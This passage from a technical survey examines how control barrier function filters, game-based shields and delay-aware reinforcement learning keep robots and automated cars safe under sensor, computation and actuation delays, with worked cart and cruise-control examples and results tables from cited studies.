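| Ignores the delay | 10.7 m |
| Predicts, assuming the car ahead keeps its speed | 12.7 m |
| Predicts, assuming the car ahead may brake at 2.5 m/s² | 14.8 m |

Molnar and colleagues simulated all three with a one-second delay. The filter that ignored the delay broke the safety rule even while the car ahead kept a constant speed. The second filter worked until the car ahead braked at 2 m/s². In the example with a 12 m gap, a second of that braking would leave a gap of 9 m instead of 10 m, so h would be −2. The automated car would be going 2 m/s too fast for its distance, although the cars wouldn't have collided.

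The third filter stayed safe throughout. If the car ahead can brake at up to 2.5 m/s², a prediction τ seconds ahead can overestimate its speed by 2.5τ and its position by 1.25τ², and the filter subtracts both errors from the prediction. With a one-second delay, the errors can reach 2.5 m/s and 1.25 m. A two-second delay would double the speed error to 5 m/s and quadruple the position error to 5 m.

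They also simulated a Segway that had to get past a moving obstacle by leaning under it. Without delay, it went under leaning backwards, but with delay it approached the obstacle, reversed to make room, and then went under leaning forwards. Both manoeuvres came from the same CBF condition, and neither was explicitly programmed.

### When the prediction is wrong

Even without other traffic, an inaccurate model of the machine can make the prediction wrong, and a longer delay usually increases the error. If the designer knows an upper limit on the error, the filter can use a stricter condition that accounts for every state within that limit. This preserves the original guarantee, but Molnar and colleagues warn that it may keep the machine far from the edge of the safe set.

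Input-to-state safety instead gives an upper limit on how far outside the safe set an error could take the machine. A prediction error makes the controller send a slightly different command from the one it would have sent with a perfect prediction, and the theory treats this difference as a disturbance. If the disturbance has an upper limit, the machine stays inside a larger set that contains the safe set, and smaller errors give a smaller set.

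For a cart driving towards a wall, part of that larger set may lie beyond the wall, so the designer has to leave a margin. If prediction errors could make h fall to −0.2 m, for example, defining h with the wall 20 cm closer than it really is would restore safety. But neither of these guarantees would apply to a Gaussian error, because it has no upper limit.

### Held actions and delays inside the machine

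Digital controllers also hold each action until the next control step, so even without delay, an action can become unsafe before the controller can change it. Delay adds a wait before the action starts. If a controller acts ten times a second and has a two-step delay, each action takes effect 0.2 s after it is chosen and then lasts 0.1 s, so the filter has to account for both the delay and the hold.

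*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) requires the CBF condition to hold for every state the machine could reach within one control step. Checking all these states would normally take too long, so the paper assumes that the machine is incrementally stable, meaning two copies of it that start close together stay close if they receive the same commands. The filter can then simulate a single path and use the same region of uncertainty around every point on it.

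An unstable machine doesn't have this property, because small errors grow. The Segway in their simulation needed an additional feedback controller to become incrementally stable. They assume that this feedback acts immediately, so on a machine with a slow main computer, it would probably have to run on a faster controller close to the motors.

For a known delay of n steps, Singletary and colleagues store the last n commands and predict the state as above. They prove that the machine stays safe if the true state is always within the allowed region around the prediction. In their simulation, a Segway with noisy sensors had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. An ordinary filter managed this at 40 control steps per second but failed at 20, and also failed when they added a 30 ms delay. The robust filter kept the Segway within the limit in these tests.

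Delay can also be part of the machine's own motion. In metal cutting, for example, a vibrating tool leaves a wavy surface, which shakes the tool again on the next pass. The tool's motion now depends on its motion one pass ago, even if the motor responds to commands immediately:

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), x(t − τ)) + g(x(t), x(t − τ)) u(t).

Predicting over stored commands doesn't help here, so *Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) treats the machine's whole recent history as its state. A control barrier functional, H, maps this history to a single number, and the history is safe if H is at least zero. The controller has to satisfy the usual condition Ḣ ≥ −α(H). Because a command can't change past states, H must depend on the present state as well as any past ones it includes.

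This theory doesn't cover random disturbances. It also addresses a different problem from slow sensors and computers, although a machine could have both.

### When the brakes have a limit

A filter that predicts perfectly may still require more braking than the car can deliver. If someone switches on the most cautious of the three cruise-control filters at a gap of 12 m, it would require braking at 16.5 m/s², far beyond what ordinary car brakes can do.

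Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, include the limit in the filter. They treat the braking command u as part of the state, and the filter adjusts how fast it changes. This allows a barrier function to depend on the command as well as the car's motion. The limit on braking and acceleration becomes

h_u = u_max² − u²,

which is negative whenever the command exceeds the limit. A second barrier keeps the required distance. Both apply at the predicted state.

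The two conditions can conflict. For example, the distance rule might require braking to increase by at least 3 m/s² per second, when the limit on the command allows an increase of only 1 m/s² per second. No command satisfies both. Kiss and colleagues derive a test for this. When the two conditions require changes in opposite directions, a solution exists if and only if

a_e/|b_e| + a_u/|b_u| ≤ 0.

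The first term is the smallest change the distance rule requires, and the second is the negative of the largest change the command limit allows. In the example, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2. The filter has no solution because the required change exceeds the allowed change.

The filter also adds a margin for prediction errors. This margin is largest near the edge of the safe set and shrinks further inside. It can create a conflict where there was none, so the designer has to repeat the test with the margin included. For their simulated car, Kiss and colleagues explain that conflicts can occur in fewer situations when the barrier includes the stopping distance, but they don't prove that a solution always exists.

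The car started at 20 m/s, 105 m behind another car travelling at a steady 14 m/s. Its target speed was 24 m/s, its braking was limited to 1.96 m/s², and the delay was 1.2 s. With a filter that ignored the delay, the car broke both the distance rule and the braking limit. With prediction, it slowed down just as it would have without delay. When the filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 s, the car broke the distance rule again, but adding the margin for prediction errors kept it within both limits.

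The guarantee behind that margin weakens as the prediction error grows. With the simulation's settings, both limits hold as long as the error changes the rate of the command by no more than 0.2 m/s² per second. If that change reaches 1.5 m/s² per second, the formula allows the car to come about 0.6 m closer than the rule permits and the braking command to reach about 3.2 m/s². If the brakes can deliver only 1.96 m/s², the guarantee relies on braking that the car doesn't have, so a designer would need to set the filter's limit below the true limit of the brakes.

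### Unknown and changing delays

A filter can handle an unknown delay by being safe for every delay in some range. Singletary and colleagues say that this makes the filter too cautious, and argue that the delay is usually easy to identify in practice. They round the delay to a whole number of control steps and include the rounding error in the region around the prediction. Their approach seems reasonable for a motor with a steady response time, but less so for a robot that receives commands over Wi-Fi.

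Molnar and colleagues note that suitable predictors exist for delays that vary over time or with the machine's state, and that their theorems could be extended to use these predictors. The filter would still need information about how the delay varies. They also describe related work on machines whose actuators have different delays, in which the faster actuators keep the machine safe until the slower ones respond.

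Kiss and colleagues suggest estimating the delay while the machine is running, which could reduce the margin, but they leave tests of this on real embedded computers to future work. A wrong estimate can be dangerous. In the cruise-control example with a one-second delay, a filter that assumed half a second would start braking at a gap of 11.7 m, a metre too late.

### Shields as games played with old information

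The shields in the first section come from solving a game in which an agent must avoid every unsafe state no matter how its environment, such as another car, behaves.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues extend this to a worst-case observation delay of δ steps. The shield receives the state from δ steps ago and keeps a queue of the δ actions chosen since. Its decision has to depend on both, because the old state alone isn't enough to determine whether a cart has since accelerated too much to stop before hitting a wall.

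When the environment is also moving, several present states are possible for the same reading and queue. An action is safe only if it is safe in all of them, and sometimes no such action exists. For example, a pedestrian may be about to step either left or right in front of a car that can't stop in time. With current information, the car can steer the other way, but with a delay it has to choose a direction before its sensors show which way the pedestrian went.

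As with the augmented state, the number of possible queues grows exponentially with the delay. To reduce the work, Cano Córdoba and colleagues use an algorithm that increases the delay one step at a time:

1. Solve the game without delay and discard every state from which the agent can't stay safe.
2. Add one step of delay. For each remaining state and queue, keep only the actions that are safe whatever the environment does next.
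3. Discard the states that have become uncontrollable, meaning that no queue leaves the agent a safe action.
4. Repeat from step 2 until reaching the required delay.

Discarding states early is valid because a longer delay cannot make an uncontrollable state controllable. An agent with newer information could ignore it and act as if it had only the older information. The computation still grows exponentially in the worst case, but the remaining game is often much smaller.

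### Choosing a replacement action

When a shield rejects an action, there may be several safe alternatives. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare two scores for choosing between them. Controllability is the longest delay at which a state would still be safe. Robustness is the smallest number of steps from a state to an unsafe one. Since the delay leaves the present state uncertain, the shield averages the score over the states the machine could be in and picks the action with the highest average. This ranking affects only how often the shield intervenes again, because every candidate is safe in the model.

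These scores are similar in many situations, but the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proves that they can differ by any amount. A robot on a narrow bridge with nothing else moving is one step from falling, so its robustness is low, but it can stay safe under any delay because its motion is completely predictable from its own commands. The opposite can happen when a state is many steps from danger but the agent will eventually have to respond to something it can't yet observe.

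Robustness generally takes less computation than controllability, because a simple search through the game finds the distance to the nearest unsafe state. Controllability requires solving the game for each delay up to some maximum.

### Driving and gridworld tests

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, on a standard automated driver they had made more reckless. In one scenario, another car approached the same intersection and could accelerate, coast or brake at any time. In the other, pedestrians near a crosswalk could move up to 1 m in any direction in each half-second step.

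The table gives the time an ordinary desktop computer took to compute each shield. This happens before the car starts driving.

| Delay | Two cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s (1 step) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s (2 steps) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s (3 steps) | 167 s | 119 s |

These times are practical, but half a second is a long step for a car, which travels 10 m in that time at 20 m/s. After the first step of delay, each additional step makes the computation take about 3.5 times as long. A 1.5 s delay would be 15 steps of 0.1 s, and if this trend continued, the two-car shield would take about 18 years to compute. This is a rough extrapolation from very few measurements, and it doesn't account for the finer grid of positions and speeds that shorter steps would need.

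With longer delays, the shields braked earlier. After 1.5 s, a pedestrian could be 3 m from the last observed position, so the shield has to treat every position within that distance as possible. No two cars collided in any tested situation, and the car never violated the pedestrian rule, which forbids driving faster than 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who is closer to the crosswalk than the car.

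The shields also switched on and off several times during a single approach, especially with longer delays. They braked in case the other car did the worst possible thing, released the brakes when newer observations showed that it hadn't, and then braked again. The repeated braking would be uncomfortable for passengers and could confuse a driver behind.

In the pedestrian tests, the car sometimes entered states in which the shield had no safe action available. The proof that rules out such states applies to the grid model, but the simulated car moves continuously between the grid's positions and speeds. The car didn't break the rule on these occasions, but the guarantee no longer covered it. A finer grid would make such errors rarer, but the computation would take longer.

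The second experiment used a gridworld in which a robot collected treasures while a child, moving partly at random, chased it. The results are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. Cano Córdoba's thesis also includes a shield that gives the robot a list of safe actions before it chooses, so the shield doesn't have to replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

| Shield | Treasures, no delay | Treasures, 3 steps | Interventions, no delay | Interventions, 3 steps |
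|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of safe actions | 50.1 | 30.2 | 117 | 182 |
| Replacement by robustness | 42.5 | 26.8 | 91 | 122 |
| Replacement by controllability | 41.3 | 27.5 | 85 | 123 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected between a third and two fifths fewer treasures, because it had to stay further from the child's last known position. Choosing a replacement action by controllability or by robustness usually gave the same action. Controllability led to somewhat fewer interventions for delays of up to two steps, but the difference disappeared at three. On this evidence, robustness seems the better default, since it gives similar results with less computation.

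### Noise and delay together

Random disturbances make the predicted state a probability distribution, and checking only its average can be misleading. In the earlier example of the cart with random bumps, the prediction without bumps looked safe, but there was a 25% chance that the cart could no longer stop.

If the disturbances have known limits, the methods above can still guarantee safety, though a longer delay usually requires a larger margin.

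One could try to extend the worst-case guarantee to Gaussian noise by choosing a limit that the noise rarely exceeds. If each disturbance exceeds the limit with probability at most p, the probability that any of them does so in K steps is at most Kp. The guarantee holds if none of them does, so the exit probability over K steps is at most Kp, with or without delay.

This bound is valid but often useless. Suppose the cart's bumps are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s per step, and the designer wants an exit probability of at most 1% over 1,000 steps. Then p must be at most 1 in 100,000, so the design must allow for bumps of up to 0.43 m/s. The worst-case design assumes that a bump this large pushes the cart towards the wall at every step. Full braking removes only 0.2 m/s per step, so under that assumption, no speed towards the wall is safe.

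The martingale bounds for stochastic CBFs are less pessimistic because they account for independent disturbances rarely all pushing in the same direction. But they require the expected value of h after each step to be high enough relative to its present value, which isn't available to a delayed controller. The controller would need an action that meets the condition in every state the machine might be in, and with Gaussian noise the range of those states is unbounded.

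Shields face a similar problem. Cano Córdoba lists the need for a deterministic model of the machine and its environment as a main limitation of the delay-resilient shields. Probabilistic shields exist for systems without delay, but many limit the risk of each decision separately. One common rule permits an action if the probability of avoiding danger afterwards is at least some fraction, such as 90%, of the highest achievable probability.

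The thesis shows how badly this can fail. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of causing a crash and otherwise returns the robot to where it started. Another action takes the robot to safety with almost no risk. The shield permits the risky action because the robot could still choose the safe one next time. But if the robot keeps choosing the risky action, it has an 88% chance of crashing within 20 attempts. Cano Córdoba notes that limiting the total risk would require a different definition of a shield.

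In principle, if the delay is known and constant, standard methods could compute the total risk from the augmented state. With three driving actions and a delay of three steps, the 1.1 million states of the two-car model would become about 31 million, which is large but probably manageable. Estimating how likely the other driver is to brake or accelerate in each situation would be harder, and the worst-case shield doesn't require those probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave delay-resilient shields for probabilistic environments to future work.

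## Making the policy itself withstand noise and delay

Training can make a policy much more robust to noise and delay, but it can't guarantee that the policy stays safe. Most algorithms for delayed reinforcement learning optimize only for reward. Tests of three recent ones (the conservative agent, ACDA and delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning) measured how much reward simulated robots earned, not how often they violated a constraint. The best evidence that training reduces violations comes from experiments that added noise but no delay.

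### Four ways to train for delay

The simplest approach is to give the policy its recent actions along with the last reading, which is the augmented state described earlier. The designer must know the delay, or at least its maximum, to decide how many actions to include. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of past readings and actions, avoids fixing this number in advance but is harder to train. Both approaches give the policy better information, but how it uses that information depends on training, and if the reward penalizes crashes only lightly, the cart will still crash.

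Alternatively, a learned model can predict the present state from the old reading and the recent actions, and the policy can act on that prediction. This works best when the delay is known or follows a regular pattern. Many models predict one step at a time, so an error in the first step carries into every later one. On a noisy machine, a single predicted state also isn't enough for safety, as the earlier example with the randomly bumped cart showed.

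With domain randomisation, the designer varies the delay and the noise during training. Alves Neto writes the objective as an average over simulator settings φ, which can include the delay, its jitter and the share of lost messages:

maximise E_φ[R(π, φ)] over policies π,

where R is the expected total reward. The designer doesn't need to know the exact delay but has to choose a range that includes it.

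Maximizing average reward can produce a policy that fails under rare delays. Suppose one training episode in 1,000 has a delay of 400 ms, and at full speed the cart then crashes and loses 100 points. Driving slowly enough to be safe at that delay lowers the reward by 1 point in every episode but prevents an average loss of only 0.1 points, so the policy with the highest average reward drives fast and crashes whenever the long delay occurs. A separate safety budget would prevent this only if it allowed fewer than one crash in 1,000 episodes.

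Adversarial training replaces the average with the worst case:

maximise min_φ R(π, φ) over policies π.

In the same example, this produces the slow cart. The designer has to set limits on the delay and the disturbances, and wide limits make the policy very cautious. The adversary is often a learned program too, so it may not find the worst case. It is also trained to lower the policy's reward, and it is trained to cause constraint violations only if the designer includes them in its objective.

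Alves Neto's comparison lists no safety guarantees for recent-action inputs, recurrent policies, learned prediction or domain randomisation, and strong guarantees only for methods with explicit safety constraints.

### Learning as if there were no delay

Most tests of these algorithms use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots such as Humanoid and HalfCheetah earn reward mainly for moving forward. Wikman and colleagues point out that motion in these tasks is deterministic, so in theory delay shouldn't matter if the policy receives its recent actions as input.

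In practice, delay still makes learning much harder. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, scored 8,608 on HalfCheetah without delay. With augmented states, it scored 2,131 at a delay of five steps and 111 at 20. Each HalfCheetah step lasts 50 ms, so a 20-step delay is one second.

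Newer algorithms therefore do part of the learning as if there were no delay. This is possible because, once the late readings arrive, a program can match each action with the state in which the robot executed it. In BPQL, an algorithm from 2023, the critic (the network that estimates future reward) learns from these matched states, while the policy still acts on the augmented state.

In *Variational Delayed Policy Optimization* (VDPO), Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained one policy without delay, then trained a second to imitate it using only augmented states. VDPO needed about half as many samples as the best earlier method, but it assumes a constant delay.

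Wu and colleagues prove that the imitating policy converges to

π_Δ(a | x) = E[π(a | s)],

where x is the augmented state, π is the delay-free policy, and the average is over the belief, meaning the possible present states s weighted by their probabilities. They also prove that BPQL converges to the same policy. In effect, the delayed policy picks one of the possible present states at random and does what the delay-free policy would do there.

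This works perfectly without noise, because only one present state is possible, but it can be dangerous with noise. Take the four equally likely states from the earlier cart example, and suppose the delay-free policy coasts in the one with 30 cm to spare and brakes fully in the other three. The delayed policy then coasts a quarter of the time, whichever state the cart is really in. Half of those times, the cart has only 9 or 11 cm to spare, so braking would have prevented a crash that coasting makes unavoidable. Ignoring later bumps, this adds 12.5 percentage points to the risk of a crash compared with always braking. The delay-free policy's training included no uncertainty about the present state, so it could not teach the policy to be cautious when that state is uncertain.

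### Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning

Lee, Kim and Han reduce the number of augmented states by merging those that imply the same current state. Suppose one cart was 1.50 m from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and has since coasted for two steps. Another was 1.51 m away at the same speed, then accelerated at 1 m/s² for one step and braked at the same rate for the next. Both are now 1.10 m from the wall at 2 m/s, so the same action is best for both.

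Without noise, merging leaves no more states than the original problem had, however long the delay. Lee, Kim and Han prove that the best policy for the merged problem is also the best for the delayed one, and that learning it takes about as many samples as learning without delay. With noise, two augmented states rarely give exactly the same belief. The method can still merge states whose beliefs differ by at most a small amount ε, and a formula bounds the resulting loss of reward but not the exit probability.

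Merging is impractical when states and actions are continuous, so the tested version uses the delay-free problem as the merged one, which is exact only without noise. It trains a delay-free policy on matched data. BPQL trains the delayed policy at the same time, with an extra term that pulls the average and spread of its actions towards those of the delay-free policy.

The table gives the average score on Humanoid, where one step lasts 15 ms. SAC without delay scored 3,228. The new method's score with a five-step delay differs from this by no more than the variation between runs.

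| Algorithm | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with augmented states | 629 | 521 | 341 |
| VDPO | 2,843 | 2,189 | 791 |
| BPQL | 3,163 | 2,890 | 1,198 |
| Delayed homomorphic RL | 3,321 | 2,996 | 1,830 |

At 20 steps, the new method scored highest on all six robots. At five and ten steps, VDPO did better on two of them.

To find out when the shortcut fails, Lee, Kim and Han added Gaussian noise to the executed actions while keeping a ten-step delay. The noise had a standard deviation of 1% to 10% of the largest possible action. The table shows how much of its noise-free score each algorithm kept on four of the five robots tested.

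| Robot | New method, 5% noise | New method, 7% | New method, 10% | BPQL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 94% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| Hopper | 100% | 85% | 68% | 84% |
| Humanoid | 95% | 92% | 84% | 89% |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 74% | 65% | 75% |

The shortcut held up well with noise of up to 5%, but the losses were substantial at 7% and 10%. On three of these four robots, BPQL kept a larger share of its score than the new method at 10% noise. On HalfCheetah, this was enough to reverse the ranking. Applying the retained shares to the noise-free scores from the main test gives scores of about 3,200 for BPQL and 2,960 for the new method.

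Motor noise may cause some of the loss on its own, because it can make a robot run worse even when its readings are current. Testing the same noise levels without delay would separate the two effects. The errors were also independent from one step to the next, so the test doesn't cover steady pushes such as wind. A score also can't show whether a robot fell more often or just walked more slowly.

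### When the delay varies

Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning assumes a fixed delay. The conservative agent described earlier, by Lee and colleagues from the same research group, holds every reading until it reaches the maximum age. In their tests, agents that used readings in the order they arrived, rather than the order the robot produced them, did worse, especially when the delay varied a lot.

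They combined the conservative agent with BPQL and drew each delay uniformly from one step up to a maximum. The average score over six robots was 0.91 with a maximum of five steps and 0.81 with ten, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is SAC without delay. With a maximum of 20 steps, the average calculated from their results is about 0.47.

These tasks are deterministic, so they can't show how much waiting hurts performance on a noisy machine. If delays range evenly from 1 to 20 steps, the average is 10.5, and the conservative agent nearly doubles it to 20. On the cart, this would nearly double the variance in speed that bumps add after the reading.

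*Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) also treats a varying delay as fixed at its maximum. It trains on a recording made without delay and builds the augmented states from it. This could help when trial and error on the delayed machine would be dangerous, though a recording contains only situations the machine has already been in.

Wikman and colleagues' algorithm, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), avoids waiting for the longest delay. It uses the scheme described earlier, in which the controller sends a table of actions and the robot selects a row according to when the message arrives. The first action in the row is for the moment of arrival, and the others are for later steps in case the next message is late.

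To fill in a row, ACDA has to predict which earlier commands the robot will have executed by the time the new message arrives. It assumes that if the new message takes k steps, the previous ones also took k steps. The prediction is right while the delay is steady but often wrong just after a sudden spike. A learned model then uses the last reading and the predicted commands to produce a compact description of the probability distribution over the robot's possible states. The policy chooses the action based on this description, so it can account for uncertainty, which it couldn't do with a single predicted state.

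Wikman and colleagues added 5% noise to the actions so that delay would matter. They simulated delays from a network that switches between good and bad periods and from a message queue, and also tested delays recorded on a library's Wi-Fi. The table gives the best average score on Humanoid. Like the conservative agent, BPQL treated every delay as if it were the longest one.

| Delay pattern | ACDA | BPQL at the longest delay |
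|---|---|---|
| Good and bad periods | 4,609 | 585 |
| Queue | 5,806 | 5,435 |
| Library Wi-Fi | 5,606 | 939 |

ACDA scored highest in 14 of the 15 combinations of five robots and these three delay patterns. Waiting for the longest delay seems to reduce the reward only slightly in some conditions but eliminate most of it in others. But the comparison put the older algorithms at a disadvantage. When Wikman and colleagues also tested them with a shorter assumed delay, which the real delay sometimes exceeded, ACDA came first in 15 of 25 tests. Each score is also the best of about 100 evaluations during training, so it probably overstates typical performance.

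The experiments used real Wi-Fi recordings but simulated robots. There is no proof that ACDA's training converges, and its objective contains no safety constraint. If messages stop arriving for long enough, the robot repeats the last action in its row. This could make the cart accelerate into the wall, so a designer would probably want the robot to switch to an onboard backup controller instead.

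### Robust safe reinforcement learning

An ordinary CMDP limits the expected safety cost in one model of the machine. Robust safe reinforcement learning requires the policy to meet the limit in every model P from some set:

maximise min_P J_r(π, P) over policies π, subject to max_P J_c(π, P) ≤ d.

As before, J_r is expected reward, J_c is expected cost and d is the budget. The model that is worst for reward may not be the worst for cost.

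Optimal transport is one way to define the set. It measures the difference between two probability distributions by how far outcomes must move, on average, to turn one into the other. Suppose the adversary may change the cart's predicted speed by an average of 0.05 m/s per step. It can make every outcome 0.05 m/s faster, or one outcome in 20 faster by 1 m/s. If the predicted speed is 2 m/s, the 1 m/s increase raises the braking distance from 1 m to 2.25 m. The policy must therefore handle rare, severe disturbances as well as small, frequent ones.

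A limit on the average change doesn't guarantee a low exit probability. If only a change of at least 1 m/s would make the cart unsafe, the adversary can cause one with a probability of up to 5% at each step. This is far too high for a cart that takes ten steps a second. Reducing this probability to 1 in 100,000 would require an average change of at most 0.00001 m/s, which is much less than the error in most simulators.

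Another kind of adversary changes what the policy observes. The attack that lowers reward, which is the harmful one in ordinary reinforcement learning, can be the wrong one for testing a safe policy. If the cart earns reward for quickly reaching a spot near the wall, making the wall appear 10 cm closer lowers its reward but makes it safer. Making the wall appear 10 cm further away may raise its reward until it crashes, so a test that checks only for lower reward would miss the danger.

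Delay causes the same kind of error. When the cart approaches a wall at 2 m/s, a distance reading that is 50 ms old makes the wall appear 10 cm too far away. The error is always in this dangerous direction during an approach, so random sensor noise is a poor substitute for delay in training.

A controller can also estimate the disturbance while the machine is running. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2024) combines a neural network with a disturbance observer. The network learns recurring errors in the model of the machine, such as skidding that the model leaves out. The observer estimates the remaining error by comparing the predicted motion with the measured motion. For example, a cart braking at 1 m/s² should slow by 0.1 m/s in 0.1 s. If it slows by only 0.06 m/s, the observer infers a push of 0.4 m/s². A CBF filter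 then uses both corrections to check the policy's actions during training.

Kalaria and colleagues trained a small physical race car to drive back and forth past a hazard, after some training in a simulator that ignored the hazard. Each method ran for ten minutes. The table gives the average number of time steps per trip that the car spent violating a constraint, and the average trip time over the last five minutes.

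| Method | Violations per trip | Trip time |
|---|---|---|
| No CBF | 146.1 | 5.42 s |
| CBF with learned correction | 7.33 | 3.42 s |
| CBF with disturbance observer | 2.60 | 3.47 s |
| CBF with both | 2.07 | 3.37 s |

This is direct evidence from a real car that a filter can reduce violations during training without slowing the car. The filter didn't eliminate violations, even though the target was zero. The difference between the last two rows is small, and the test was short.

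The observer's error has a known limit only if the disturbance changes no faster than a known rate. The observer also needs current readings. In the simulations, the wind changed direction continuously at 5 Hz. If this means five full turns a second, a 100 ms delay would make the observer's estimate point in the opposite direction to the wind, and using it to correct for the wind would double the error.

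### Large robot policies under inference delay

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually takes longer than one control step to compute its next action chunk. The robot can stop and wait, which *FutureRTC* (2026) calls synchronous execution, or keep moving, which is asynchronous execution.

*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains that in asynchronous execution with a delay of d steps, the first d actions after each new observation still come from the previous chunk. This worsens the sudden movements that can occur at the switch between chunks even in synchronous execution.

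*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* handles the switch to a new chunk by holding fixed the actions the robot will execute before that chunk is ready. The model then generates the rest of the chunk to continue smoothly from them. Like VLASH, described earlier, this method uses commands the robot has already committed to, but it can't account for a person who moves after the last camera image.

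Many VLAs generate a chunk by refining random noise, so different noise gives different chunks for the same image. *PACT-VLA* (2026) generates several candidate chunks and uses observations that arrive during the computation to choose between them. It needs no retraining and improved results in two simulated benchmarks and on real robots. If someone's hand enters the scene during the computation, the robot could in principle pick a chunk that avoids it. But the model generated all the candidates before the hand appeared, so there may be no safe one.

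Developers mostly judge these methods by whether and how quickly the robot completes its task, so a robot that knocks over a glass while putting a bowl on a plate still counts as successful. Liu and Thapa Magar's study of a rotated camera, described earlier, counted such violations separately. Smoother switching may well reduce violations by preventing sudden movements, but developers can't confirm this from task success alone.

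### Can training replace a filter?

Yang and colleagues argue in *CBF-RL* that the policy itself can be made to withstand noise. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, using a CBF filter, a reward for safe actions, both, or neither. They then tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts. In the noisy version, the robot's velocity had a random error with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal.

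| Used in training | Filter at run time | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | Yes | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter and safety reward | No | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Safety reward only | No | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% | 55.0% |

Training with both the filter and the safety reward taught the policy enough about safety that the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time with no filter at run time. But removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7% without noise and 8% with noise. A policy trained with the filter but not the safety reward did worse without the filter than a policy that had never had one, probably because the filter had always corrected its mistakes.

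Yang and colleagues also ran policies without a filter on a real humanoid. It avoided obstacles even when the operator's commands would have steered it into them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high, while a policy trained without their method stumbled on them. These demonstrations show that the training carries over to hardware, but they don't give a failure rate. None of the simulated tests in the table included delay.

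Training on a range of delays doesn't guarantee safety outside that range. Suppose the cart's policy was trained with delays of up to 200 ms and learned to start braking from 2 m/s when the cart is 1.45 m from the wall. Without noise, this leaves 5 cm to spare at the longest delay in training. If the computer stalls for 300 ms, the cart hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. Even within the range, training covers only a sample of situations, and the policy may fail in others.

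A filter designed for a 200 ms delay can make the same mistake, because its guarantee depends on how accurately it models the machine. For a complicated machine, such as a humanoid carrying an unfamiliar load, an accurate model may not exist. A policy trained with many different loads could then be safer than a filter with a precise but wrong model.

The filter has the advantage of explicit assumptions, so an engineer can measure the delay while the machine is running and switch to a backup controller before the delay exceeds the limit. It is much harder to tell where a trained policy stops being safe. Alves Neto recommends combining a delay-aware policy with a safety filter. This seems the best choice for any machine that could injure someone, because a well-trained policy should need few corrections and the filter can catch some of its remaining mistakes.

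## The response time of the safety layer itself

A safety filter has its own delay. It has to detect the danger, find a safe action and send it to the motors, and the machine keeps moving in the meantime. Recent filters take from 0.2 ms to more than 200 ms to compute a response, largely depending on whether they start from measured positions or from camera images. Even a fast correction can do harm if it leaves the machine in a position that the policy never encountered in training.

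### The four stages of an intervention

The first stage is detection, which lasts from when the situation becomes dangerous until the filter has a reading that shows it. Decision is the time the filter needs to choose a replacement action. Switching then lasts until the motors receive that action instead of the policy's, including any wait for the next control step. Finally, the brakes or motors need time to produce the new force.

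Suppose these stages take the cart 100, 40, 20 and 40 ms, or 200 ms in total. The cart keeps applying the policy's old action until the brakes respond, and that may be the action the filter rejected. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s and accelerating at 1 m/s², it travels 42 cm in those 200 ms and reaches 2.2 m/s. It then needs another 1.21 m to stop, so the filter has to trigger at least 1.63 m from the wall, plus the noise allowance described earlier.

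A designer who counted only the 40 ms of decision time would set the trigger at 1.12 m, and the cart would hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s. A filter that predicts the machine's state over a known delay can be wrong in the same way if the delay value omits a stage. Published response times usually include only the decision time.

The filter's computing time can also delay every action, even safe ones, if the filter must approve each action before the motors receive it.

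### Switching to a backup or adjusting the action

When a filter rejects an action, it can hand control to a backup controller or search for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Switching is usually faster because the backup produces its action without a search. But near the edge of the safe set, the motion can become jerky as the policy repeatedly pushes the machine outward and the backup pushes it back. Adjusting the action is gentler, but it may leave the machine as close to danger as the filter allows, with little margin if the next response is late.

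*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested both approaches on simulated robot arms. A latent safety filter estimates safety from a neural network's internal summary of the camera images, so it doesn't need a list of object positions. The paper's filter also takes an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle", and uses part of π0.5 to turn the images, the instruction and the arm's position into one set of numbers.

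A second network, the critic, estimates how safe an action is. Its training builds on the equation

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))},

where h(s) is the safety of the present state and f(s, a) is the next state. V is therefore the lowest safety value the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The equation assumes that each action leads to a single known next state, so it has no allowance for random disturbances. The filter only adds a small fixed margin for errors in the critic.

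If the critic rejects an action, the filter can directly use the output of a third network, the safe actor. Alternatively, it can generate 100 actions from the safe actor and 100 variations on the original action, then choose the one closest to the original from those the critic accepts.

The simulated arms act 20 times a second, so each decision has 50 ms. On an H100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor, direct switching took about 43 ms, nearly all of it spent processing the images and instruction. Searching through 200 candidates raised the total to about 220 ms, more than four times the limit. The search starts only after the critic rejects an action, so the filter is slowest when the robot is in danger.

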